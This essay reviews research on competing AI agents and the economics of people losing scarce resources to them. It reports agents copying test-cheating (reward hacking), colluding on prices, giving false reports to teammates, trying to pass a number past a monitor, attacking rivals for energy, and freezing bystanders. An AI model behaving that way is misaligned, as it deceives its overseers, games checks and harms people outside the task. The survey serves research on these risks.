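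Two copies of one model may be unusually good at this, so a test of different models better shows whether diversity protects people. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four sellers in a similar market, using the cheapest Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. Each combination of models had 20 runs of 200 rounds. In the table below, sellers' profit is 0 under full competition and 1 under monopoly, while buyers' benefit is 1 under full competition and 0 under monopoly.

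| Four sellers | Sellers' profit | Buyers' benefit |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| All Gemini | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| All GPT | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.94 |

Buyers did best in the fully mixed market, which had one seller of each kind. This supports Drexler's point about diversity, but prices settled in only 5 of that market's 20 runs, so the benefit to buyers may owe as much to one erratic seller as to diversity. Buyers also did worse with a mix of Gemini and Claude than with Claude alone, and across all the mixed markets, sellers' profits were not significantly lower than in single-model markets.

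Agents can harm people even when they fail to collude. The four GPT sellers' prices drifted to an average of 2.62, above the monopoly price of 2.05, so they lost customers and earned less than if they had competed. Buyers were also worse off than under a monopoly.

Lee's results also suggest that the threat of retaliation is less important. After the first 30 rounds, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the next round only 22 percent of the time and Claude sellers only 18 percent. DeepSeek sellers took advantage of this by charging slightly less than their rivals, and earned more. Prices stayed high in many of these markets because the sellers had stopped adjusting them, which resembles a shared habit more than mutual deterrence.

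Telling agents not to collude may not help. *Institutional AI* (2026) studies AI sellers that choose how much of two products to supply. It builds on earlier work in which AI sellers divided the market without communicating. According to Lee, collusion fell when an outside system enforced rules against it, but not when the agents were only told to avoid it.

### Agents that lean the same way

In every run of Lee's experiment, every Gemini seller opened with a price of 3.00 and every Claude seller opened with 2.50. They had no history to respond to and could not consult one another. In 4 of the 20 runs with only Gemini sellers, the price stayed at 3.00, so high that each seller earned less than half what it would have by competing. This doesn't require collusion, since four copies of the same model made the same first guess and then kept to it.

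Models from different companies can also share a preference for text written by models. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024 preprint, published in PNAS in 2025), Laurito and colleagues tested how models choose between texts written by people and texts written by other models. The models mostly preferred products and scientific papers described by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The researchers also asked people to choose, because the model-written text might simply have been better. They warn that AI agents that make economic decisions could end up discriminating against humans in general.

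A reanalysis of the data, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found no detectable sign that models favoured their own writing over that of other models, so this preference may reflect a shared taste rather than loyalty among AIs. A shared taste may be worse for people than self-favouritism. If half of AI buyers choose the human seller 60 percent of the time and the other half 40 percent, human sellers get half the sales. If all the buyers lean towards the AI seller by the same amount, human sellers get 40 percent.

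Competition could correct such a bias, since a buyer that overlooks good human products makes worse purchases, and a rival without the bias can buy those products cheaply. But this works only if some rivals don't share the bias. Human sellers can also ask a model to rewrite their descriptions, although they then depend on AI to reach their customers.

Similar behaviour can also spread by imitation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models. The agents received programming tasks with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. They could submit correct code anyway or report the problem, but their instructions forbade them to write code just to get past the test.

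When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could see one another's earlier code. Of those who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Catching the cheats helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too.

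Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, none of it labelled as accepted or rejected. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest.

These agents imitated one another, with little sign that they were conspiring. In another experiment, a message from the cheater recommending the cheat made no difference: 53 of 84 agents cheated with it, compared with 54 without it. The agents were also teammates working on software, with no scarce resource to compete for. Still, the result suggests an answer to Carlsmith's question about why many uncoordinated agents would act against people around the same time. One agent might find a way to gain at people's expense, and others might copy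 it once they saw it succeed.

Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Honest agents could slow the spread if they spoke up early. When an honest agent warned the team about a cheat that carried no label, 20 percent of the others cheated. If the system had already accepted the cheat, 82 percent cheated despite the same warning. This is a problem for any plan that relies on AIs to protect people by reporting one another, because when an agent outbids a town for electricity, every other agent can see that the sale went through.

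## What happens when today's AI agents compete for a scarce resource?

Unlike Vaid, other researchers have made agents compete for scarce resources, such as server time, energy, cheap computing and customers. Their agents often asked for more than was available, and in one experiment they overcrowded one server while another was idle.

### Seven agents and too few places

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents decided in each round whether to request a place at a shared resource, such as a charging station, that had between one and six places. If there were enough places for all the requests, each agent that had requested a place gained a point and each of the others lost a point. If there were too many requests, those that had requested a place lost a point and the others gained one.

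The agents ran on small, old language models, such as GPT-2 from 2019. Each model saw how many agents had made requests in recent rounds and predicted the next number. Johnson's program turned the prediction into *q*, the probability that the requests would fit. The agent then made a request with probability

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*),

where *p* is the agent's disposition. An agent with *p* = 1 follows the forecast, and one with *p* = 0 does the opposite. No agent knew how many places or rivals there were.

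Johnson compared five populations. In the simplest, identical agents made requests at random at a fixed rate. The others added learning from past scores, a mixture of models, or both, and the most elaborate also let agents form groups with similar dispositions. Johnson ran each of the three mixed populations 20 times at every capacity, with 500 rounds per run.

When the resource had room for fewer than about half the agents, the simplest population overloaded it least often. When it had room for more, the mixed populations that learned did best and almost never overloaded it. Grouping helped when places were scarce because the agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, plus one loner, which limited how many tried to use the resource at once. With two places, grouping cut overloads by about 12 percentage points. Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two chargers should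 run identical cheap software, while seven cars sharing five chargers should use varied models that learn.

However, the simplest population had an advantage. Johnson set its request rate to the number of places divided by the number of agents, so its requests were already matched to the supply. With one place, such agents overload the resource in about 26 percent of rounds. The comparison therefore shows that agents following a well-chosen random rule can do better than agents that have to learn, but not that more intelligent agents generally do worse.

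When the resource had room for only one agent, the most elaborate population overloaded it in 91.5 percent of rounds. Agents that followed their forecasts still "won" 84.2 percent of the time, because holding back during an overload counts as a win. Requests stayed within capacity in only 8.5 percent of rounds, so these agents must have won at least 75.7 percent of all rounds by going without the resource.

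The formula helps explain why. If a model gives a 10 percent chance that the requests will fit, a follower makes a request 10 percent of the time and an agent that does the opposite makes one 90 percent of the time. Three such opposite agents would overload a single place in 97 percent of rounds, even if no follower made a request. The followers would score well because they predicted the crowd correctly, but a follower that needed electricity would still run out.

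### Larger models and cautious agents

A companion study, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), used larger commercial models and told each agent how many places and agents there were. Its 43 experiments had three or four agents, one or two places, and the same scoring rule. When four agents shared two places, the larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds. Smaller models did so in 53.8 percent, and agents flipping coins would have done so in 31.25 percent.

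The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in other ways, such as how much randomness they added to the agents' choices. Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. If four agents overload two places in 72.5 percent of rounds, the average agent must be part of an overload in at least 54 percent. Yet Mori and Johnson classify 19 of 20 agents from their four-agent experiments with larger models as a type that took part in overloads in only 21 percent of rounds on average.

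Giving the agents a sentence or two of instructions had a clearer effect. With three agents and one place, agents told to be optimistic overloaded the resource in 89 percent of rounds, compared with 25 percent for agents told to be cautious and avoid crowds. A well-chosen random rule did about as well as the cautious agents.

Caution could leave an individual agent worse off, though. About a quarter of all the agents were of a type that made requests in only a fifth of rounds, and roughly nine in ten of those requests ran into an overload. Their longest stretch without a place averaged 73.5 rounds, and three of them never got a place in 100 rounds. These agents were the most like human bystanders of any in the experiments, because they rarely competed, and when they did, others had usually filled the resource.

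### Five services on one server

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, let agents choose how much to request. Five agents, which produced images, text, video, code and speech, shared a server with 20 units of computing power. Each could ask for between 2 and 8 units per round. If the requests came to more than 20, each agent received

its request × (20 / total requests)².

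Because of the square, asking for too much wastes computing power as well as redistributing it. If all five agents ask for 4 units, each gets 4. If one of them asks for 8, it gets 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. If all five ask for 8, each gets only 2, half of what they would get if they all asked for 4. None can do better by asking for less, so this is the Nash equilibrium.

Huang and colleagues told some agents to put the quality of their own work first, told others to put staying within the limit first, and gave a third group both aims without ranking them. They ran each version three times, for five rounds each. The agents that put their own work first wasted the most, but overuse occurred in all three versions. Some agents refused to ask for less and counted on the others to do so.

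No one in this experiment represents the public, but the formula shows how much someone who did would get. Suppose a clinic uses the same server and always asks for 2 units. If five agents ask for 8 units each, the requests total 42 and the clinic gets 0.45 units. If twenty agents ask for 2 units each, the minimum allowed, the total and the clinic's share are the same. As in the earlier model of a shared power grid, many agents making small requests can leave people with as little as a few making large ones, and no agent dominates in either case.

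### Crowded and idle at once

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) seem to have found the opposite problem in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish within four rounds and could send it to either of two simulated servers. Server B could process two jobs per round. Server A was down for two rounds, then recovered and could process six jobs per round, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as down.

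Few agents discovered the recovery without help. In a test where no agent had yet succeeded at A, agents running on GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried A in 1,152 decisions, even when reminded of the rules. With the more detailed of two report formats, a 69-word explanation of how A might recover led 58 percent of Luna agents and 99 percent of Haiku agents to try it.

Too many agents also chose the recovered server. In the final round of another test, nine jobs remained and the agents saw a record of one successful request at A. Seven requests to A and two to B would have finished eight jobs. Instead, almost all the agents running on Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 chose A, which left B idle and finished about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents leaned towards B and finished 4.88 jobs on average. Nine agents that each chose A with a probability of 74 percent would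 have finished 7.4 jobs on average.

Each agent had instructions to finish its own job, so none was holding back. An agent that joined eight others at A had a six-in-nine chance of success, while B would certainly have accepted its job. The agents crowded together because they had the same information and the same model. When Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different random number, without saying what it was for, Sol agents finished 7.25 jobs instead of 6. When all nine agents in a group received the same number, they finished only 5.12. Different numbers also helped Gemini agents, but made little or no difference to Luna and Haiku agents.

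This finding is compatible with the overloads in the other experiments. Nine agents competed for six places on one server while two places on the other went unused, and both problems arose because the agents acted alike.

A person with a job to run could have used B without waiting. At A, they would have entered a lottery against nine agents and had a 60 percent chance of success. People can't rely on agents leaving capacity unused, because a small change in what the agents know may lead them to use it. Unused server time also disappears at the end of the round, whereas land or fuel that agents overlook remains available.

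### Allies, sellers and false reports

Huang and colleagues also studied agents that could gain an advantage over particular rivals. Three agents, A, B and C, each had a two-stage job that needed 10 hours on one graphics processor. The first 20 hours were cheap. Later hours cost five times as much, and the agents couldn't afford to run either stage in them. An agent that had just finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue.

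When this favour was free, A and C tended to promote each other. They used all 20 cheap hours and finished both stages, while B never got to start. In four of six trials, A used its first favour to promote C, sometimes describing C as an ally. When the favour cost $80, the alliance was temporary and agents shut out a rival less often.

One agent had to lose under the rules, because three jobs needed 30 hours, so this may not be the conspiracy of two against one that it looks like. If the agents had taken turns, each would have finished the first stage and none would have had enough hours for the second. A also had an innocent reason not to promote B, which was already next in line. Still, B lost everything to two agents that had nothing against it, much as people would under the squeeze argument.

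In another experiment, three AI sellers set prices over ten rounds for a product that cost each of them 10 to supply, and the seller with the lowest price won each sale. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusion if prices kept rising or stayed at 15 or more, which happened in 4 of 15 runs. They call this tacit collusion, although the sellers could send one another messages.

The number of collusive runs varied with the instructions:

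| Sellers' instructions | Runs with collusion |
|---|---|
| Maximise total profit | 1 of 5 |
| Also value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| Also have a patient, reward-seeking personality | 3 of 5 |

The difference between none and three could easily be chance. If the added personality had no effect, a gap that large between those two sets of runs would appear about one time in six. In the other 11 runs, prices fell or stayed low, so competition usually protected buyers.

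Several other scenarios involve agents putting their own interests ahead of the group's:

- **False reports:** One agent could see how valuable each place on a map was and had to tell another. Its instructions put the team's score first and its own second, but 72 of its 128 reports were false. It often steered the other agent away from the best places and then took them itself.
- **Bargaining:** A supplier that knew the most a buyer could pay captured up to 68 percent of the gain from a deal.
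- **Unpopular work:** Three agents had to claim all three steps of a project or it would fail. When two of the steps paid badly, all three runs failed.
- **Taking over a job:** A warehouse agent lost points while it waited for a slower colleague. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it took over the colleague's work in 9 of 10 runs. With GPT-4o-mini, it never did.

Agents that had a reason to coordinate secretly didn't always succeed. Two GPT-4o-mini agents tried to pass a number past a monitor and failed in all ten runs. The remaining scenarios concern teamwork more than scarcity. In these, agents followed a mistaken majority or leader, kept to outdated instructions, failed to ask about unclear requests, duplicated work, or distorted a message as they passed it along. In one scenario, three agents with conflicting customs struggled to agree on a plan until another agent began suggesting compromises.

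### Agents that could kill for energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025) based the experiments in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. Their language-model agents used energy every round and died when they ran out. They could collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The agents' instructions explained these options but gave no goal.

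In one experiment, two agents began next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no way to find more. GPT-4o agents attacked in 83 percent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash agents in 50 percent. Agents on the other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku agents shared energy in 83 percent of trials. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per model.

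Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but their results don't support this well, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 agents never attacked. Telling GPT-4o agents they were players in a simulation game cut their attack rate from 83 to 17 percent. The agents may have been acting out a story about survival, which would make the results a poor guide to what an agent would do if a real power supply were at stake.

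In a separate test, agents were told to cross a deadly poison zone to collect treasure. GPT-4o agents complied in only a third of trials, compared with every trial when the route was safe. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agents always crossed the zone.

The experiments with more agents are more relevant to the question of mild power-seekers. On a grid with two energy-rich patches, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had plenty, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. So some agents seemed to stop gathering once they had enough.

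Even easily satisfied agents can exhaust a supply if there are enough of them. When Masumori and Ikegami let GPT-4o-mini agents reproduce freely, the population grew exponentially, although nobody had told the agents to reproduce. Running so many agents became too expensive, so the researchers limited later populations to 60.

### Competing for an audience

People's attention and choices are scarce too. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. Each model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign message or social media post, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The model then learned from the version most of them preferred. One of the two training methods also taught the model to predict the audience's comments.

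They measured harmful content before and after training. The table gives results for the method that used the comments:

| Messages with harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist campaign messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
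| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasise relative changes, such as a 188.6 percent rise in Qwen's social media disinformation. Most of the changes are small in absolute terms, and Llama's social media disinformation fell. But harmful content usually increased even though the models had instructions to remain truthful, and a small increase could matter if a great many agents competed for attention.

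Like a bystander, the audience here bears any harm from a contest between others. El and Zou counted misleading messages but didn't measure what the audience lost by believing them. They also asked real people to choose between sales pitches, and 56 percent of the choices favoured the trained Llama model's version. This shows that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but not whether they harmed anyone.

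The results also don't isolate the effect of competition. El and Zou compared models before and after training, so a lone seller that trained its model to please customers might have produced the same increase. In a real market, a rival could gain customers by exposing a false claim, but these models had no chance to do that.

### Measuring what a bystander loses

Only one of these experiments measures a bystander's loss directly. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (first released as *When Empowerment Disempowers*) places an AI assistant, its user and a bystander on a 5-by-5 grid. The user and bystander are simple programs that move towards their own goals, and boxes can block their way. The assistant can move the boxes but has no information about the bystander's goal.

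The measure, called empowerment, is how much a person's actions affect the situation a few steps later. For example, if someone chooses equally often among four actions that lead to four different outcomes, their actions carry 2 bits of information about the outcome. If the assistant blocks the way so that all four actions lead to the same outcome, empowerment falls to 0. The experiment measures the bystander's empowerment over three steps and compares it with what it would be if the assistant acted at random.

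The researchers gave the assistant one of two aims, either to increase the user's empowerment or to work out the user's goal and help with it. They used 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities.

| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost when the assistant increased the user's empowerment | Bystander lost when the assistant pursued the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
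| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant's aim made a large difference in the last row, where the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. An assistant pursuing the user's goal nearly always left the bystander worse off. The researchers suspect it treated the bystander's movements as interference. An assistant with the other aim already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to freeze them.

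Some losses came from neglect. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start. The assistant could have moved the box but learned to leave it there, because freeing the bystander didn't help the user.

The researchers also told the assistant to increase the user's and bystander's empowerment equally. Among the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out, this improved the bystander's position in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, so a company whose customers want the most helpful assistant may have little reason to adopt this approach.

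The percentages include every loss, however small, so they don't measure how much influence the bystander lost. The experiment also measures influence over events rather than a share of a resource.

### Who was missing from the experiments

In the table below, an agent was "held in check" if its rivals stopped it from gaining at others' expense. Cases where a rule built into the simulation stopped it don't count.

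| Experiment | Number of agents | What was scarce | Did rivals hold an agent in check? | Was a bystander's loss measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | 7 in the main tests | 1 to 6 places | No | No |
| Mori and Johnson | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 places | No | No |
| Huang and colleagues, shared server | 5 | 20 units of computing power | No | No |
| Huang and colleagues, cheap computing | 3 | 20 cheap hours | No, two allies often shut out the third | No, the loser was a contender |
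| Huang and colleagues, sellers | 3 | Sales | Yes, prices stayed low in 11 of 15 runs | Only through the prices buyers paid |
| Ezaki and colleagues | 16, with 9 in the final-round tests | Places on two servers | No | No |
| Masumori and Ikegami | 2 in the attack tests, up to 60 in others | Energy | Not tested | No |
| El and Zou | 2 competing messages | Audience choices | No | Partly, through misleading content |
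| *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* | 1 assistant | Space to move | Not possible with one assistant | Yes, as lost influence |

Rivalry protected outsiders most clearly in the sellers' market, where every seller wanted the buyers' money. In most of the other experiments, agents could compete for a resource but could not punish a rival that took too much, so those experiments provide little evidence about whether rivals would resist an agent that grew too strong.

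They provide even less evidence about the human share. When five agents overuse a server, the experiment records how much computing power the agents lose, but no person is waiting to use it. Researchers could add the clinic from the earlier example and keep its request at 2 units while increasing the number of agents from 1 to 20. They could also let agents report or penalise one another in only some runs. If the clinic received more computing power when agents could punish overuse, and kept it as more agents joined, rivalry would be protecting it. If the clinic's supply kept shrinking even though the agents stopped one another from dominating, competition would be squeezing it.

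## Can humans lose their share without anyone taking it by force?

The agents in the server experiments divided computing power by a fixed formula. Markets divide scarce things by price, so AI agents could get most of a resource by paying more than people can. People could also lose their share gradually if agents that spend resources on people grow more slowly than agents that don't. Both processes can happen without theft or war, and without any one agent becoming dominant.

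### Priced out

Suppose a person needs 10 units of electricity a year and earns $20. Demand from AI then raises the price of a unit from $1 to $4, but the person's earnings stay the same. The effect on the person depends on how many units they get from assets they own, such as solar panels or a share in a power station.

| Units owned | Money left after using 10 units, at a price of 1 | At a price of 4 |
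|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Can afford only 5 units |
| 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 15 | 25 | 40 |

Someone who owns nothing used to spend half their earnings on electricity and now can't buy enough of it. Owning 5 units is enough to get by. Anyone who owns more than 10 ends up with more money than before. Someone with 15, for example, uses 10 and sells the other 5 at the higher price.

Rivalry among AI agents therefore helps people who sell and hurts people who buy, because the agents raise the price when they bid against one another. If the agents colluded to keep their bids low, the owner of 15 units would lose money and the person with none would be able to afford electricity again.

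Owners can also lose their protection by selling their spare land and spending the money. They will later face the same prices as people who never owned any, while owners who rent out their spare land benefit again when rents rise further.

High prices can deprive people of necessities even when there is enough for everyone. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that this happened in Bengal in 1943, when a famine killed millions. By Sen's estimate, Bengal had about 13 percent more food that year than in 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime spending had raised incomes in Calcutta, and the wages of rural labourers fell far behind the price of rice. Other researchers dispute the harvest figures.

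### Land, people and machines

The economist Anton Korinek has built a model of what happens when AI agents compete with people for something that nobody can make more of, such as land. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats humans and machines alike. Both use resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and both supply labour. In the simplest version,

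output = *T*^*α* × (*A*ₕ*L*ₕ + *A*ₘ*L*ₘ)^(1 − *α*)

where *T* is the fixed supply of land, *L*ₕ and *L*ₘ are the numbers of humans and machines, and *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ are their productivity. Landowners receive a fraction *α* of all income.

Machines multiply until one more of them would produce only enough to pay for its own upkeep. At that point, nobody will pay a person more than it costs to have machines do the same work:

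human wage = cost of maintaining a machine × *A*ₕ/*A*ₘ.

If a machine costs 20 a year to maintain and does the work of ten people, a person can earn at most 2.

The table shows the effect on people's total income, assuming that landowners receive half of all income and that a fixed population of 25 shares the land equally. Each person needs 10 a year to live. The table starts at the point where machines are just productive enough to be worth running.

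| Productivity of machines | Wage | Income from land, per person | Total per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just worth running | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 times as high | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 5 times as high | 2 | 50 | 52 |
| 10 times as high | 1 | 100 | 101 |

The machines make people richer as long as people own the land, because more machines increase demand for it. A person without land can live on wages at first, but those wages stop covering living costs as soon as machines improve. If AI agents owned all the land, every person would be in that position. Korinek calls the machines "emancipated but broke" in the opposite case, where people own the land and machines earn only their upkeep.

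In the full model, the human population can shrink too. Korinek shows that as machines become ever more productive, both human wages and the number of humans fall towards zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- AI agents have no property rights, so the income from the fixed resource goes to people.
- AI agents have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into what people consume.
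- AI agents need something that nobody can produce without human labour.

The second condition looks hard to meet, since AI agents need electricity and the land to generate it on. The third protects people in the same way as human cooperation does in Mohseni's model, and this protection weakens as AI agents need people less. Korinek rejects the idea that businesses would always need human customers. Machines can produce goods for other machines, so an economy could keep running without people.

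In this model, people without land can become unable to support themselves without any agent dominating, even though every market is competitive. Competition among the agents contributes to this by continually pushing the price of labour down and the price of land up.

AI agents might come to own land without breaking any law. Korinek (2018) points out in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* that they could save more patiently than people do or use their resources more productively. The policies he lists include a regular income for everyone, large enough to live on, and a reserve of resources for human use. The reserve protects people better against rising prices. In the electricity example, a reserve of 10 units meets a person's needs at any price, while a payment of 10 covers all of those needs when the price is 1 but only a quarter of them when the price is 4.

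Governments could also tax the agents. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, imagine an AI entity that owns all the capital, spends part of what it produces on its own goals and reinvests the rest. Taxes on wages and human consumption raise little in such an economy, so the government taxes the AI's capital and gives the money to people. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at around 4 percent a year.

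A higher tax would give people more at first and less later. Say the AI starts with 100 and would grow by 10 percent a year without the tax. A 4 percent tax raises 4.4 in the first year, and the revenue then grows by 5.6 percent a year. A 20 percent tax raises 22 in the first year but shrinks the AI's wealth by 12 percent a year, so by the tenth year it raises less than the 4 percent tax would. The AI in this model always pays, but real AI agents might not respect human taxes and property.

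### Does comparative advantage keep wages up?

Many economists doubt that wages would collapse, because people can be worth hiring even if machines are better at everything. They need only a comparative advantage, meaning that they give up less by doing a task than a machine would. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) applies this argument to AI.

In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power can provide medical care worth $1,000 or engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor can provide care worth $200 in the same time. The AI's care is worth five times as much, but using the computing power for medicine would mean giving up more valuable engineering, so the AI does the engineering and the human doctor sees the patient.

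How much the doctor can earn depends on the value of computing power. Replacing the doctor would take a fifth of the computing power, which could earn $400 in engineering, so the doctor can charge the full $200 without being replaced. But if computing power became so plentiful that its best remaining use was worth only $100, a fifth of it would cost $20. The doctor would still have a comparative advantage in medicine but could charge no more than $20.

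Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, including one too low to buy food. When people were the only workers, wages couldn't stay below the cost of survival for long, because workers died and the shortage of labor pushed wages back up. If AI can do every job, wages can fall to the cost of running the AI, which may be much less than the cost of feeding a person. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also concludes that wages would settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work.

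Smith replies that computing power won't lose its value, however plentiful it becomes. A richer society finds new and more valuable uses for AI, so using it to replace a doctor would still mean giving up something better. Barnett accepts that innovation could keep wages high for many years, but thinks it must eventually slow down. Even 1 percent growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, a number larger than the count of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, scarce land and energy would push wages down. Barnett guesses there is about a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence by 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125.

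Smith and Barnett disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Smith's argument depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people, and he thinks computing power may be one because chip factories are expensive and hard to build. He accepts that the argument fails if the main limit is energy, which people need too. AI's owners could then bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford fuel or food. In a 2026 repost of the article, Smith says this is the real economic danger of AI and favours laws to stop data centres from using too much energy and land.

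Humans could lose their share the way horses did. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but the urban land under their stables had become more valuable for other uses. Smith also mentions the Colorado River, where agricultural businesses use most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. He expects governments to step in before people starve. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before, and that nothing in economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one.

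Low wages need not make people poor. In *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), three founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, predict that wages will collapse while most people become much better off, partly through their investments. People with investments would then be in the same position as the landowner in Korinek's model. This is good for people who own enough, but it doesn't help someone whose only asset is the ability to work.

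### What data centres have done to electricity prices

Data centres already compete with households for electricity. The bidders are companies, not autonomous AI agents, and people still decide what to build and how much to pay. The Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reports that Korinek regards technology companies as the nearest thing to independent AI agents today, because they absorb large amounts of resources to maintain and improve themselves. But these companies have human shareholders and must obey human courts. Their purchases show how demand for AI can affect prices, but reveal little about how AI agents would behave.

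The most detailed figures come from PJM Interconnection, which runs the power grid in 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and the District of Columbia. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. It forecasts demand to decide how much capacity to buy, and customers pay for that capacity. A planned data centre can therefore raise other people's bills before it is built.

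Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets, estimates how much of the cost is due to data centres. Utility Dive, a trade news site, reported the monitor's estimate for the December 2025 auction, and later those for the July 2026 auction and the last four auctions combined. The wholesale figure comes from Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026).

| | Due to data centres | Total cost | Share |
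|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 auction | $6.5 billion | $16.4 billion | 40% |
| July 2026 auction | $6.3 billion | $16.4 billion | 38% |
| Last four auctions | $29.4 billion | $63.6 billion | 46% |
| Wholesale power, January to July 2026 | $10.48 per megawatt-hour | $116.53 per megawatt-hour | 9% |

The last figure is much lower because capacity makes up only about a sixth of the wholesale cost of power. Data centres accounted for more than half of that sixth. At $10.48 per megawatt-hour, a household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay about $105 if its supplier passed on the full amount. Utility Dive (2026) notes that the figure leaves out any effect of data centres on the price of energy or transmission.

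Most of the effect comes from forecasts. About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in the December auction was for data centres that didn't exist yet. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that the monitor found forecasts of future data centres raised capacity prices by 61 percent, while existing and committed ones raised them by 4 percent. Costs for three auctions totalled $47 billion, and Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid's Power Cost* (2026) attributes $23.1 billion of that to data centres. The association's headline mistakenly attributes the full $47 billion to unbuilt data centres.

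These forecasts may be too high. Utilities have since lowered theirs, and analysts at Jefferies said that PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts from an additional purchase planned at 6,800 megawatts (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). In November, the monitor and state consumer advocates said that holding the next auction in December as planned could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). If the data centres never open, people will have paid more because of expected competition that never happened.

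Data centres explain only part of the recent rise in prices. Wholesale power in PJM cost 46 percent more in the first seven months of 2026 than a year earlier, and energy accounted for most of the increase. Monitoring Analytics attributes 45 percent of the rise in energy prices during the first half of the year to penalty prices, which apply when too much power flows through a transmission line, and another 35 percent to fuel and other consumables. It argues that PJM triggered many of the penalties without good reason by lowering the lines' limits in its software.

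Who should pay for new power lines is also in dispute. Maryland's consumer advocate, Lapp (2026), says that $22 billion of recent transmission projects are overwhelmingly for data centres, and that Maryland customers will pay $2 billion of this although few of the data centres are in their state. Lapp's office has filed a complaint about this with federal regulators.

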